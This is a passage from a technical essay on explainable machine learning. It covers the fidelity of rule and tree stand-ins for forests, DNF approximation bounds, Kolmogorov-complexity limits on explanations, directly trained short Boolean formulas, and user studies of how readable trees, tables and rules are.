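| P and (A or (not G and W)) | 4 | none | 100% |

Solvers that find the best small tree or rule list for labelled data can also approximate a learned classifier. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out that this only requires replacing the labels with the classifier's predictions. The resulting tree or rule list has the highest possible fidelity for its size, but only on the training inputs. Even deciding whether a single tree agrees with a given tree ensemble on every possible input is NP-hard.

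Fidelity also differs from accuracy. With two classes, whenever the stand-in and the model disagree, exactly one is right. If a model is 90% accurate and a stand-in has 95% fidelity on the same cases, the stand-in's accuracy can therefore be anywhere from 85% to 95%. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) includes a useful control: alongside stand-ins fitted to a forest's predictions, it trains a reference tree on the original outcomes. Each leaf of that tree must hold at least 10% of the training cases, so the tree has at most ten leaves.

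One small tree may miss patterns that a forest captures, so some stand-ins use several trees. *Clustering-Based Artificial Tree Ensembles for Random Forest Approximation* (2026) varies the number of trees in simulations and on regression benchmarks, where the forest predicts a number rather than a class. Fidelity generally rises with the number of trees. But a stand-in classifier with several trees has to combine their outputs by voting, which is what made the original forest hard to write as a flat list of rules.

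### Fidelity depends on the inputs

The shorter formula "P and A" disagrees with the classifier on only one kind of patient, who has chest pain, open arteries, poor circulation and a weight over 75. That is one of 16 possible inputs, so the formula's fidelity is 94% if all inputs count equally. If such patients make up 30% of a clinic's cases, its fidelity there is only 70%. A fidelity figure should therefore be reported with the inputs it covers.

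The difference can be large for all sizes of stand-in. For example, a forest of 21 trees that each test a different feature computes the majority of the 21 features. A single tree that tests only d of those features does best by outputting the majority of those d. The table gives this tree's fidelity for two populations. In the first, all inputs are equally likely. In the second, half of the applicants have each feature with probability 80%, and the other half have each with probability 20%.

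| Features tested | Leaves | Fidelity, all inputs equally likely | Fidelity, two kinds of applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 58.8% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6 | 63.4% | 89.6% |
| 5 | 20 | 67.1% | 94.2% |
| 7 | 70 | 70.4% | 96.7% |
| 11 | 924 | 76.5% | 98.9% |
| 15 | 12,870 | 82.9% | 99.6% |
| 21 | 705,432 | 100% | 100% |

In the second population the features are correlated, so a few of them predict the rest. Real data often have this property, and short formulas can then have high fidelity. The high figure is correct for that population, but it doesn't apply to "what if" questions. Changing one applicant's features step by step soon produces combinations that are rare in the population, and fidelity on those may be closer to the first column of percentages.

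The inputs don't have to come from a dataset. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) studies attacks that rebuild a hidden model from its answers to queries, and reports fidelity on a test set separately from its main results. In its own attack on forests, the number of queries grows more slowly than the number of nodes, which the paper attributes to the redundancy of large forests. That redundancy can make a short expression possible without any errors.

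### What an error allowance saves in a DNF

Theorems about approximation usually treat all 2^n inputs as equally likely. In the central result for majority, *Approximation by DNF* (O'Donnell and Wimmer, 2007) proves that for any fixed error rate between 0 and ½, some DNF with 2^O(√n) terms is wrong on at most that share of inputs. It also proves that no DNF can do better, except for the constant in front of √n in the exponent. An exact DNF for majority needs nearly 2^n terms, which is 2 × 10^29 for 101 features.

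*Approximating Boolean Functions with Disjunctive Normal Form* (Yang and Tan, 2020) works through the construction, which picks terms at random. Each term joins w randomly chosen features with AND, and there are about 0.69 × 2^w terms. If a share p of an input's features are yes, a given term holds with probability p^w. When p is ½, the chance that at least one term holds is about 50%. When w is large, moving p slightly away from ½ changes this chance a lot, because p^w changes quickly. With 101 features and w = 39, an input with 55 yeses satisfies 19 terms on average, while an input with 46 yeses satisfies 0.02.

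Applying the formula to 101 features gives the following average errors. At least one DNF of each kind does as well as the average.

| Literals per term | Terms | Inputs with the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 710 | 27% |
| 20 | 727,000 | 17% |
| 39 | 3.8 × 10^11 | 9% |
| 51 (exact) | 2 × 10^29 | none |

The constant in the exponent greatly affects the formula's size. √101 is about 10, and 2^10 is about a thousand, but the version with 9% error has an exponent almost four times as large, which makes it too long for anyone to read. The 710-term version is shorter but wrong more than a quarter of the time. The errors fall mostly on close votes. In the 39-literal version, inputs with 49 to 52 yeses account for almost nine-tenths of the errors.

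The saving shrinks if the errors may go in only one direction. Suppose every rule on the list must be valid, so that the stand-in never accepts an input that the model rejects. Each term must then guarantee a majority by itself, which takes at least 51 literals, so it accepts at most 2^50 inputs. The vote accepts 2^100 inputs. If the total error may not exceed 10% of all inputs, the terms must cover at least 80% of the inputs the vote accepts. This takes at least 0.8 × 2^50 terms, or about 9 × 10^14, over 2,000 times as many as when errors may go in both directions. The difference is far greater for large n. *On DNF approximators for monotone Boolean functions* (Blais, Håstad and colleagues, 2013) proves that a one-sided stand-in with 10% error needs at least 2^(n − O(√n log n)) terms, which is not far below the exact number.

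Parity benefits less from small error rates. Blais and Tan (2013) show in *Approximating Boolean functions with depth-2 circuits* that a DNF with 2^((1−2ε)n) terms can compute the parity of n features with an error rate of ε. For ε = ¼, the construction splits the features into two halves and accepts if either half contains an odd number of yeses. This is right whenever the total is odd, because exactly one half is then odd, and wrong only when both halves are odd. With 20 features, it takes 1,024 terms instead of the 524,288 needed for exact parity. At an error rate of 5%, however, the construction takes 2^18 = 262,144 terms, which is still half the number needed for exact parity.

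Accepting errors helps even less for most functions. Blais and Tan prove that for almost every function, a DNF with any fixed error rate below ½ still needs a number of terms at least proportional to 2^n/n. O'Donnell and Wimmer construct a function for which every DNF or CNF with 1% error has size at least 2^Ω(n/log n), even though the function is monotone, meaning that changing an input from no to yes never causes a rejection.

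Adding layers of AND and OR reduces the size more than accepting errors does. Amano proves that circuits with d alternating layers need size 2^Θ(n^(1/(2d−2))) to approximate majority. The exponent is on the order of √n for a DNF, which has two layers, and the fourth root of n for three layers. For 10,000 votes, these roots are 100 and 10. With no limit on the number of layers, a sorting network of modest size computes majority exactly, so there is no need to accept errors.

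### One tree in place of a forest

For trees, *Constructive derandomization of query algorithms* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2019) bounds the depth a single tree needs to approximate a forest's score, which is the average of its trees' outputs on a scale from 0 to 1. If the forest's trees have depth q, a single tree with depth at most proportional to q/ε can match the score with a mean squared error of at most ε over uniformly random inputs. This depth does not depend on the number of trees or features.

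The proof draws a few trees at random from the forest and stacks them, as in unrolling. Some choice of c trees has a mean squared error of at most 1/(4c). Stacking five trees of depth 4 gives a single tree of depth 20, with up to about a million leaves and a typical error of about 0.22 in the score. Reducing the typical error to 0.1 takes 25 trees, which give a depth of 100 and up to 2^100 leaves. Blanc and colleagues turn this existence proof into a deterministic algorithm whose running time is exponential in q/ε.

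A tree that closely approximates a forest's score may still not preserve its decisions. In a forest of 101 one-test trees on different features, the share of yes votes is close to ½ for most random inputs. A tree with a single leaf that outputs 0.5 has a mean squared error of only about 0.0025, but it matches the forest's decision on only half of the inputs, whichever class the leaf is assigned. The theorem gives useful fidelity only if few inputs have a vote share near the threshold.

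Guaranteeing a small error on every input requires a much deeper tree. For forests of this kind, Blanc and colleagues show that a single tree whose score is always within 0.1 of the forest's must have a depth proportional to the number of features. Their argument gives a depth of at least 80% of that number.

If votes are never close, however, the conversion needs no errors. If at least two-thirds of the trees agree on every possible input, a 1989 theorem by Noam Nisan implies that a single tree with depth at most proportional to q³ makes exactly the same decisions. Blanc and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the shallowest such tree. Trained forests may well violate the condition on unusual inputs, because ordinary training does not enforce a wide margin there.

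### Limits based on the shortest program

Two recent papers look for limits that hold for every kind of explanation, not just DNFs or trees. Both use Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object, such as a function or a text.

In *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025), Shrisha Rao proves that an explanation with a lower Kolmogorov complexity than the model's function must give a different answer on at least one input. This follows almost directly from the definition of Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that computes a function. An explanation that agreed with the model on every input would be the same function, so it would have the same complexity.

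The theorem guarantees only that the stand-in is wrong on at least one input, out of perhaps 2^256. Rao also argues that the average error must be above zero, but this isn't true when some inputs have probability zero. A simpler stand-in can differ from the model only on inputs that never occur, such as an applicant who is both under 30 and over 60, and its average error is then zero.

Rao makes a much stronger claim about functions picked at random, that for nearly all of them, any explanation even slightly shorter than the truth table has an error rate of at least 25%. The proof works only for programs shorter than about 0.18 × 2^n bits, which is 189,000 bits for 20 features. The claim is false for longer programs, because a program could store three-quarters of the table and answer "no" for the remaining inputs. It would be wrong on about half of those, or 12.5% of all inputs.

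Rao concludes that nothing simpler than the model can explain it perfectly. That is true if "the model" means the shortest program that computes its function, but a model file can be far longer than that program. The mofn-3-7-10 forest, for example, is equivalent to a 15-node diagram. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so the theorem can't show in advance whether a particular forest has such a short equivalent.

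Kolmogorov complexity is a poor guide to the length of a DNF. A DNF can serve as a program, so a function with high Kolmogorov complexity cannot have a short DNF. But a function with low Kolmogorov complexity can still need a long one. For example, a program of a few lines can compute the parity of 100 features, but a DNF for it needs 2^99 terms.

Rao's result on smooth scores is closer to the practical question of how much a formula shrinks when some error is allowed. Suppose a score depends on five inputs between 0 and 1, and the scores of any two points differ by no more than the distance between the points. Splitting each input's range into 12 equal intervals and giving each resulting block a constant score keeps the error within 0.1, but takes 248,832 blocks. Allowing an error of 0.2 reduces this to 6 intervals per input, or 7,776 blocks, which is 32 times fewer. With ten inputs, doubling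 the allowed error would reduce the number of blocks by a factor of about a thousand. The result does not cover a forest, because its score jumps at each threshold.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, connect the length of an explanation to the difficulty of the task. They require complete faithfulness, which means that a fixed program can compute the model's output probabilities from the explanation to any precision. They prove that, on average and up to a constant and a logarithmic term,

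log-perplexity + length of the explanation ≥ complexity of the correct output, given the input

Log-perplexity is lower when the model assigns more probability to the correct output. As in data compression, a standard code can use the explanation's probabilities to identify the correct output with about as many extra bits as the log-perplexity. The explanation and these bits together form a program that turns the input into the correct output, so their combined length is at least that of the shortest such program.

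The inequality barely constrains a yes/no classifier. The correct output is always "yes" or "no", and a short program of fixed length can print either, so the right-hand side never exceeds a small constant. The bound can matter for systems that produce long texts or images, although Suzuki and Wang accept that nobody can compute the complexity of such a task in practice. They recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use. Their framework leaves open how much shorter a given amount of unfaithfulness would make the explanation.

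### Errors on rare but important cases

A stand-in with 99% fidelity can miss every case its reader cares about. If a hospital's model marks 100 out of 10,000 patients as urgent, a stand-in that always answers "not urgent" agrees with it 99% of the time. Reporting fidelity separately for each class would reveal the problem, since it is 100% for the patients the model does not mark as urgent and 0% for those it does.

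For a tree, *ReasonX* (2026) defines the fidelity of each leaf as the estimated probability that the model gives the same answer as the tree for an input that reaches that leaf. The stand-in "P and A" has three leaves. It always agrees with the forest for patients without chest pain and for those with both chest pain and blocked arteries. For patients with chest pain but open arteries, it agrees on three inputs out of four. A patient in that last group should see 75%, not the overall figure of 94%. These separate estimates require enough cases in every leaf, though, and are least reliable for the rarest groups.

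Fidelity measured over all possible inputs can be even more misleading. Thirty features allow about a billion inputs, while a lender may have only 10,000 customers. A stand-in could be wrong about all of them and still have a fidelity of 99.999% over all inputs.

High fidelity also does not prove that a model lacks some property. Even if a stand-in with 99% fidelity does not include age, the model might still use age to decide the other 1% of cases. To rule this out, an auditor has to run a solver on the model itself, as in the check for protected features described earlier.

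Someone fitting a stand-in can give important cases more weight. In the hospital example, counting each urgent patient 99 times reduces the score of "always not urgent" from 99% to 50%, so the learner can score much higher by finding rules that identify urgent patients. This makes errors on those patients less likely, but they can still occur.

A stricter option is to require the formula to match the model exactly on one part of the input space and allow errors elsewhere. For example, a lender might require that the formula never approve a loan that the model would refuse. A solver can check this the same way it checks equivalence. But the same one-sided condition made the DNF for majority much longer.

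## Training a model that is short in logic from the start

A stand-in imitates a larger model, so it inherits that model's mistakes and adds its own. Someone who needs a short expression can instead skip the larger model and fit the expression directly to the labelled data. The expression is then the classifier itself rather than an approximation of one, though keeping it short may make it less accurate. On some datasets the loss is less than one percentage point, but on others a single decision tree is much less accurate than boosted trees.

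### The best formula of each length

*Short Boolean Formulas as Explanations in Practice* (Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues, 2023) uses a solver to find, for each maximum length, the formula with the fewest errors on the training data, choosing the shortest if several tie. It then tests each formula on cases held out from training. As the maximum length grows, the training error keeps falling, but at some point the error on the held-out cases stops falling or begins to rise, and the search can stop there.

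This search is easier in principle than minimising an expression for a trained model. A candidate formula can be checked on a few hundred rows of data, whereas checking its equivalence to a model involves all 2^n inputs.

Longer formulas eventually do worse on new data because they fit accidents in the training data. Suppose 70% of applicants with a certain combination of features repay their loans, so the best possible rule for this combination is wrong 30% of the time. If the training data contain only two such applicants, there is a 58% chance that both had the same outcome. In that case, a formula long enough to single out this combination makes no training errors on it. Otherwise it gets one of the two wrong. Its average training error on this combination is therefore 21%, which is lower than the 30% error rate of the best possible rule.

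Jaakkola and colleagues show that, with k features fixed in advance and n training cases, the lowest training error is on average at most ½√(2^k/n) below the lowest true error. With 1,000 cases, this limit is 0.045 for three features and 0.51 for ten, which is too large to guarantee anything.

They tested the method on three datasets: German credit decisions, breast tumours and radar readings of the ionosphere. Each category of a categorical input became a feature, and each numeric input became one feature recording whether its value was above the median. They trained on a random half of the cases. The table also gives the error of always predicting the more common class and the lowest error they cite from other work.

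| Dataset | Cases | Features | Length | Literals | Error | Error of one fixed answer | Lowest cited error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 1,000 | 68 | 6 | 3 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Breast cancer | 683 | 9 | 8 | 4 | 0.047 | 0.35 | 0.026 |
| Ionosphere | 351 | 34 | 7 | 4 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.04 |

The lengths count connectives and negations as well as features. The credit formula is

not (negative balance and long loan) or management job

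which refuses an applicant only if the account is overdrawn, the loan period is above the median and the applicant has no management-level job.

Approving everyone gives an error of 0.30, compared with 0.27 for the formula and 0.24 for the best cited model, so the formula achieves only half of the best cited model's improvement. The share is 94% for breast cancer and 69% for ionosphere. The cited errors come from other experiments with different splits. The formulas' errors are slightly too low because Jaakkola and colleagues used the held-out half both to choose the length and to report the error.

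### Letting the search choose the thresholds

In a follow-up, *Globally Interpretable Classifiers via Boolean Formulas with Dynamic Propositions*, Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues (2024) let the solver choose the cut point for each numeric input while it searches for the formula. They also kept the data used to choose the formula's length separate from the data used to measure its accuracy. In each of ten rounds, they set aside a tenth of the cases for the final test and split the rest 70 to 30 into training and validation data. They stopped the search when two lengths in a row did worse on the validation data than the best so far.

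The formulas were compared with random forests and XGBoost on seven datasets: bank marketing, breast cancer, diabetes, German credit, heart disease, hepatitis and student dropout. The gap in accuracy was less than one percentage point for bank marketing and largest for German credit, at four points. Average formula lengths ranged from 2.3 to 8.8 symbols. One breast cancer formula with three literals classifies a tumour as benign if three cell measurements are below 6, 7 and 5 respectively, and it was right on 97.1% of the test cases.

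Formulas this short make questionable rules easy to notice. One formula predicts that a customer will subscribe to a deposit after a marketing call if the customer has subscribed before or the call lasts at least 767 seconds. Nobody knows the length of a call before making it, so that condition can't help choose whom to call. A version of the method that uses intervals predicts diabetes for patients aged 25 to 60 with a glucose value of 128 to 196, so it would predict no diabetes for a patient with a value of 250.

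On several datasets, the version restricted to median thresholds was as accurate as the more flexible versions or slightly better, because more choices mean more ways to overfit. The exception was student dropout, where the search placed the cut at two completed course units instead of the median of five.

The search can be very slow. Its average training time per round ranged from 19 seconds to more than five days on a computing cluster, while the forests and XGBoost took less than five minutes on a laptop.

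### Charging a price for each literal

Another way to keep a formula short is to make length part of the score. Su, Wei and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable Two-level Boolean Rule Learning for Classification*, train DNFs and CNFs by minimising

training errors + θ × number of literals

where θ is the price of a literal. If θ is 2, an extra literal is worth adding only if it removes more than two training errors. They found this objective hard to optimise directly, so their better algorithms replace the error count with the number of changes a rule would need in order to classify each case correctly. A rule that is nearly right then scores better than one that is far off, which gives the algorithm a direction in which to improve.

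On the Pima diabetes data, the best of these algorithms gave the following test errors.

| Terms allowed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 26.7% | 22.7% | 23.7% | 24.1% | 24.9% |

The two-term version uses six literals on average, while an older rule learner used 85 literals and had an error of 25.0%. The comparison slightly favors the two-term version, because Su and colleagues report the best of 18 penalty values by test error. But even if its true error were a percentage point or two higher, the older learner's 79 extra literals would have improved accuracy very little.

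### A four-literal formula and a 15-tree forest

The ionosphere data also allow a rough comparison with a converted forest. Ji and Darwiche trained a forest of 15 trees with a depth of at most 4, which was right on 84.91% of its test cases. The formula by Jaakkola and colleagues was right on 86%. A decision diagram for the formula needs four nodes, one for each literal, compared with 264,003 in the diagram listed for the forest.

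This is weak evidence about accuracy. The forest classified 45 of its 53 test cases correctly, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 92%. The formula was tested on about 175 different cases. The diagram also belongs to a different forest of the same shape, because Ji and Darwiche took the diagram's size from experiments by Murtovi and colleagues. The forest is also shallow, and both it and the formula probably miss real patterns in the readings, since a neural network cited by Jaakkola and colleagues had an error of only 4%.

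The difference in size is much too large for these problems to explain, and it suggests that much of a converted model's length may contribute nothing to accuracy. The dataset has 351 readings, and a decision tree needs at most 350 tests to reproduce a forest's answers on all of them, because each test must separate at least one reading from the others. The rest of the 264,003 nodes can matter only for inputs outside the dataset. Some of those inputs may turn up later, so the extra nodes may still be useful, but the data contain no evidence on whether the forest handles most of those inputs correctly.

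The size gap depends on the logical form here too. Written as unrestricted circuits, one for each class, the forest has only 504 nodes in total. The formula and its negation need seven nodes each, so the forest is still 36 times as large, but this is a much smaller gap than the one between the two diagrams.

### Tsetlin machines with short clauses

A Tsetlin machine, which classifies by a vote among its clauses, can also be trained with a limit on clause length. In ordinary training, a clause that matches an example of its class is rewarded for including literals that are true of that example. *Building Concise Logical Patterns by Constraining Tsetlin Machine Clause Size* (Abeyrathna, Abouzeid and colleagues, 2023) withholds these rewards once a clause exceeds its limit, so this kind of feedback can then only remove literals. The limit is soft, because a second kind of feedback, which corrects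 false matches, can still add them.

The table gives accuracy, with the average number of literals per clause in brackets. Each accuracy is the lowest of five runs' peak values.

| Dataset | Limit of 4 | Limit of 32 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports news | 98.65% (1.7) | 98.2% (2.6) | 94.14% (44.1) |
| Film reviews | 81.28% (1.3) | 85.67% (2.8) | 84.23% (27.0) |
| California house prices, five bands | 64.2% (3.1) | 65.26% (17.2) | 65.79% (20.2) |
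| Handwritten digits | 98.34% (3.0) | 98.38% (19.9) | 98.32% (47.7) |
| Vehicle or animal photos | 87.01% (13.5) | 93.99% (20.1) | 94.18% (60.4) |

For text, shorter clauses often improve accuracy, possibly because long clauses fit chance patterns in the training documents. On house prices, the study's only ordinary tabular classification task, accuracy was highest with no limit on clause length. A limit of 4 lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points and shortened the clauses to less than a sixth of their unrestricted length.

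A limit of 1 is too tight for the photos. The clauses contain 30.8 literals on average, and accuracy falls to 69.82%. Abeyrathna and colleagues explain that the machine never finds patterns accurate enough to settle on, so the corrective feedback keeps introducing new literals.

Reducing the number of clauses costs accuracy as well. These are the results for the handwritten digits.

| Clauses | Limit of 1 | Limit of 4 | No limit |
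|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 88.20% | 95.96% | 97.04% |
| 1,000 | 90.22% | 97.67% | 98.05% |
| 8,000 | 92.09% | 98.34% | 98.32% |

With a limit of 4, a machine with 250 clauses is 2.4 points less accurate than one with 8,000. The digits could be far easier than most tabular problems in this respect, because accuracy is near its maximum in most of the table.

Short clauses make each vote easier to read, but the model still decides by vote, so its DNF can still be large. The earlier example with five three-literal clauses on each side needed a DNF of 5,944 terms, and with one literal per clause it would still need 252. With 125 one-literal clauses on each side, each on a different feature, the DNF needs about 10^74 terms.

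A decision diagram for that machine needs only 15,750 nodes, because one-literal clauses add up to a linear classifier and the diagram can keep a running count. But a linear classifier cannot represent some functions, such as "exactly one of A and B". Abeyrathna and colleagues show that a machine limited to one-literal clauses never converges to the patterns this function requires.

### Networks made of logic gates

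A network can also be built from logic gates from the start, so there are no weighted sums to convert. In one common design, each gate has two inputs, and training chooses which of the 16 possible yes/no functions of two inputs it computes. Such a choice has no gradient, so during training each gate outputs a weighted mixture of all 16 functions. The functions are written as formulas that also work for values between 0 and 1, such as ab for "a and b" and a + b − ab for "a or b". After training, each gate keeps only the function with the largest weight. This can change some answers, so the relevant accuracy is that of the finished circuit.

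Converting the finished network to an NNF circuit takes at most six ANDs and ORs per gate. The worst case is a gate that checks whether its inputs differ, which needs three to compute the result and three to compute its negation. If the network picks a class by counting how many of each class's output gates are on, a sorting network can do the counting, as it can for a Tsetlin machine. The circuit's maximum size is therefore known before training begins. But the circuit is still unrestricted, and with many thousands of gates it would be no more readable than a converted forest of the same size.

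### How far behind short models are

The models that a short model must compete with have improved. *TabArena* (2025), a continuously maintained benchmark for tabular data, finds that boosted trees are still strong, but that neural networks have caught up when they get more training time and several versions of a network are combined. Foundation models, which are networks trained in advance on many tables, do best on smaller datasets, and combining different kinds of models gives the best results overall. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) presents a recent foundation model.

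These leading methods are harder to convert into logic. A tabular foundation model takes the labelled training table as input along with the new case, so a conversion would have to cover both the transformer and the table. Combining several kinds of models adds another weighted sum on top. The short formulas nearly matched random forests in 2024, but matching random forests does not mean matching the best current methods.

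*XNNTab* (2025) reports macro F1 scores for simple and complex models on the same seven datasets. Macro F1 balances missed cases against false alarms within each class, then averages over the classes, and a perfect score is 1. XGBoost beats a single decision tree on all seven datasets, by between 0.015 and 0.19. Logistic regression beats the tree on two of them. The gap between XGBoost and the better of the two simple models is below 0.05 on five datasets, 0.098 on the sixth and 0.19 on the seventh, where the tree scores 0.448 and XGBoost 0.638. Restricting a model to a short expression may lower the score by more than these gaps, since a single tree can have hundreds of leaves.

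Some models that are considered simple can also need long logical expressions. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared seven interpretable classifiers on 79 two-class datasets and found no stable ranking. Explainable boosting machines, which add up a separate curve for each input, had a slight advantage, and naive Bayes did poorly on most datasets. The scores of the others, including decision trees of depth 6 or less (at most 63 tests), largely overlapped. But an explainable boosting machine adds up scores, as boosted trees do, so it can need as long an expression as they do. The comparison included no forests or boosted trees, so it does not measure the gap between them and the interpretable classifiers.

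### Why the gap might be small, and why it might persist

Noise in the labels is one reason to expect a simple model to do nearly as well as a complex one. If applicants with identical records sometimes repay and sometimes default, no classifier can predict every outcome. Once a formula gives the more common answer for each large group of applicants, a more detailed model can gain little accuracy. Many different functions then score almost equally well, as McTavish and colleagues found for small trees on COMPAS, and some of those functions are probably short. Billa and colleagues also see strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in a study by Kruschel and colleagues of models that add up separate curves.

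The strongest results for short formulas, however, come from small datasets, where a long formula would overfit before it could show any advantage. The best length may increase with more data. In the 2024 experiments, student dropout was the only dataset where the search generally ran out of time before validation accuracy began to fall. The time limit therefore determined the formula's length, and a longer formula might have been more accurate.

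Sometimes the pattern in the data is long in logic. One example is the majority vote of 21 independent features, where a tree that tests five of them is right on only 67% of inputs. More data or a better search would not help. A weighted sum would be short and accurate here, so it is worth trying a linear model before concluding that a problem requires a forest.

Training methods may also explain part of the gap. *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) reports that its method's average accuracy on 30 datasets was 2.6% higher than the next best rule learner's. However, its rules have soft thresholds. If an age threshold is 55 with a margin of 5 on each side, a person aged 53 counts 70% as below it and 30% as above it. The model combines these partial matches numerically, so reading its rules as ordinary ANDs and ORs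 would give a different classifier.

Training a large model first may even be better. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) selects between 5 and 30 rules from a tree ensemble and compares them with models of the same size trained directly on the data. The extracted rules consistently made better predictions. The tasks were regression, where the model predicts a number, so the result may not carry over to yes/no decisions. Still, a large ensemble could be useful as a source of candidate rules even if nobody converts it to logic or deploys it.

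### Handing some cases to a larger model

A short model doesn't have to classify every input. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) studies small trees that pass the inputs reaching their weakest leaves to a black box. A tree's coverage is the share of inputs it classifies itself. Lowering the coverage makes fewer decisions readable but improves accuracy on the inputs where the tree does worst.

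When the tree decides a case, the path through the tree explains the decision without a solver. The black box decides the remaining cases, which are as hard to explain as before, and an exact expression for the combined classifier still has to include the black box. Users can see which of the two decided a case, whereas they can't tell where a surrogate model disagrees with the model it stands in for.

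The choice between a tree and a rule list seems to matter little for this purpose. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* compares its trees with Frost and colleagues' 2024 decision lists on 13 datasets, with ten random splits of each. At equal coverage, it finds no evidence of a difference, and on the three largest datasets the two never differ by more than 0.4 points.

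## Judging whether people can use the expression

Counting literals, terms or nodes measures only the length of an expression. To test whether people can use it, researchers give them a table, tree or formula, ask questions about it, and record how quickly, accurately and confidently they answer. The expressions in these experiments are far smaller than most converted models. The kind of question can affect people's performance more than the length of the expression does.

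### Tables, trees and rules

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared decision tables, binary decision trees, ordinary rules and oblique rules, whose conditions combine several inputs in a weighted sum. The 51 participants were business students who had never used any of these formats. The students classified credit applicants, checked statements about a classifier and judged whether two classifiers were equivalent. They were faster, more accurate and more confident with the tables.

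In these tables each input matches exactly one row, so a reader can stop after finding it. But the accepting rows form a DNF whose terms never overlap, so the table has at least as many accepting rows as the shortest DNF has terms. A majority vote over 21 features would need at least 352,716 accepting rows. The format that worked best for the students therefore doesn't help when the flat list is too long.

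Other studies ranked trees first. Booth, Muise and Shah (2019), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map*, suggest that the rankings differ partly because the studies measured different things. One measured only accuracy, and another measured only how understandable people said the models were.

### The question can matter more than the tree

*What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) tested trees with 3 to 11 leaves that sort animals into classes such as mammals and insects. Of the 69 respondents, 52 answered all 98 questions. The table shows the four tasks that had right and wrong answers.

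| Task | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 97.6% | 17.8 s |
| Check a statement about a class | 96.0% | 15.9 s |
| Say which features must change to reach another class | 87.7% | 27.3 s |
| Find an unusual property within a class | 72.8% | 25.9 s |

The depth of the deepest leaf people had to reach to answer the question slowed them most. More leaves also slowed them, but only when the question was not trivial. On the last task, which requires comparing branches, data-mining experts were right 89% of the time and students 64%. Piltaver and colleagues warn that surveys of students alone could be biased, which applies to the study of credit tables too.

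The animals come from the zoo dataset. An earlier section described a boosted model for that dataset that converts to a diagram of 290 nodes, while the largest binary tree in the survey has 21. Someone could probably still use the diagram to classify an animal, because the model has only 16 distinct tests and no path needs to repeat one. But finding an unusual property would require comparing branches throughout the diagram, and people got more than a quarter of such questions wrong on trees with at most 11 leaves.

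### Longer rules and new concepts

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) varied rule sets in several ways at once. The rules described the food preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Participants predicted the system's recommendation, checked a recommendation they were given, or said whether changing one fact would affect whether a recommendation was right.

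The experiment on length used rule sets of 2, 5 or 10 lines. Each additional line added about one second to response time, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two settings. Another experiment used 1, 3 or 5 concepts, which are combinations of conditions that recur in the rules. Each additional concept added about six seconds. Repeating the same condition in more lines had no significant effect.

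People took 8 to 13 seconds longer to answer when a concept was named and defined on a separate line than when each rule spelled out the combination in full. None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy, probably because Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed. The results also leave out more than half of the 900 recruits, most of whom failed the practice questions. Some may have been rushing to get paid, but others may have found even small rule sets too hard.

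### Does the logical form matter?

Booth and colleagues tested DNF's reputation for being readable. They recruited 25 people at MIT and asked each of them 60 questions about agents that drove on a highway, sorted emergency patients or played a hand game. For each question, participants saw a situation and a formula and decided whether the formula was true in that situation. The formulas came in eight forms, including DNF, CNF, ordered decision diagrams and deterministic decomposable circuits, all written as indented lists in English.

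Participants answered 92.6% of questions correctly and took 32.5 seconds per question on average. Formula size affected their time and confidence but not their accuracy. They were not significantly faster, more accurate or more confident with DNF than with the other forms. With 25 participants, the study could easily have missed a small advantage.

Negation was a clearer problem. Formulas that applied "not" to whole groups of conditions affected accuracy, and 23 of the 25 participants found "none of" particularly hard. An NNF circuit avoids this because it negates only individual features.

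Booth and colleagues planned to test two more forms, one of which lists every accepted input separately, as the truth-table conversion does. They dropped both after pilot participants refused to work through such long formulas. An indented list must repeat a shared part wherever it occurs, so the experiment tested nesting but not the reuse of intermediate results that keeps circuits small.

### Reading a model and noticing its mistakes

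All these experiments test whether people can work out what an expression implies. A reader may also want to know when to distrust it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, studied this in four experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two or eight features, and only some participants saw its weights. Every version made the same predictions, except for one unusual apartment.

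People who saw the two-feature model's weights were best at predicting its output. But they followed their model no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model without weights, although following it would have made their estimates more accurate. Seeing all eight weights made people the worst at predicting the output, behind even the two groups that saw no weights.

One test case was an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model valued each bathroom at $350,000, so it predicted a price that was far too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The difference almost disappeared in a later experiment when people saw a note that the apartment was unusual, which suggests that the weights had distracted them from noticing this.

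A linear model isn't a logical formula, but the same could happen with a logical formula. The diabetes formula from the previous section predicts no diabetes for a glucose value of 250. That mistake is easy to spot in the formula, but a nurse busy checking a patient against each condition might miss it. Using fewer features may not help. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) found no evidence that the number of features affects people's ability to pick the more accurate model.

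### Why a compact circuit can be hard to follow

Few converted models are anywhere near the sizes in these experiments.

| Expression | Size |
|---|---|
| Formula trained directly on the credit data | 3 literals |
| Longest rule set tested by Lage and colleagues | 10 lines |
| Largest tree tested by Piltaver and colleagues | 11 leaves |
| Diagram for the zoo model | 290 nodes |
| Circuits for the twonorm forest | 835 nodes |
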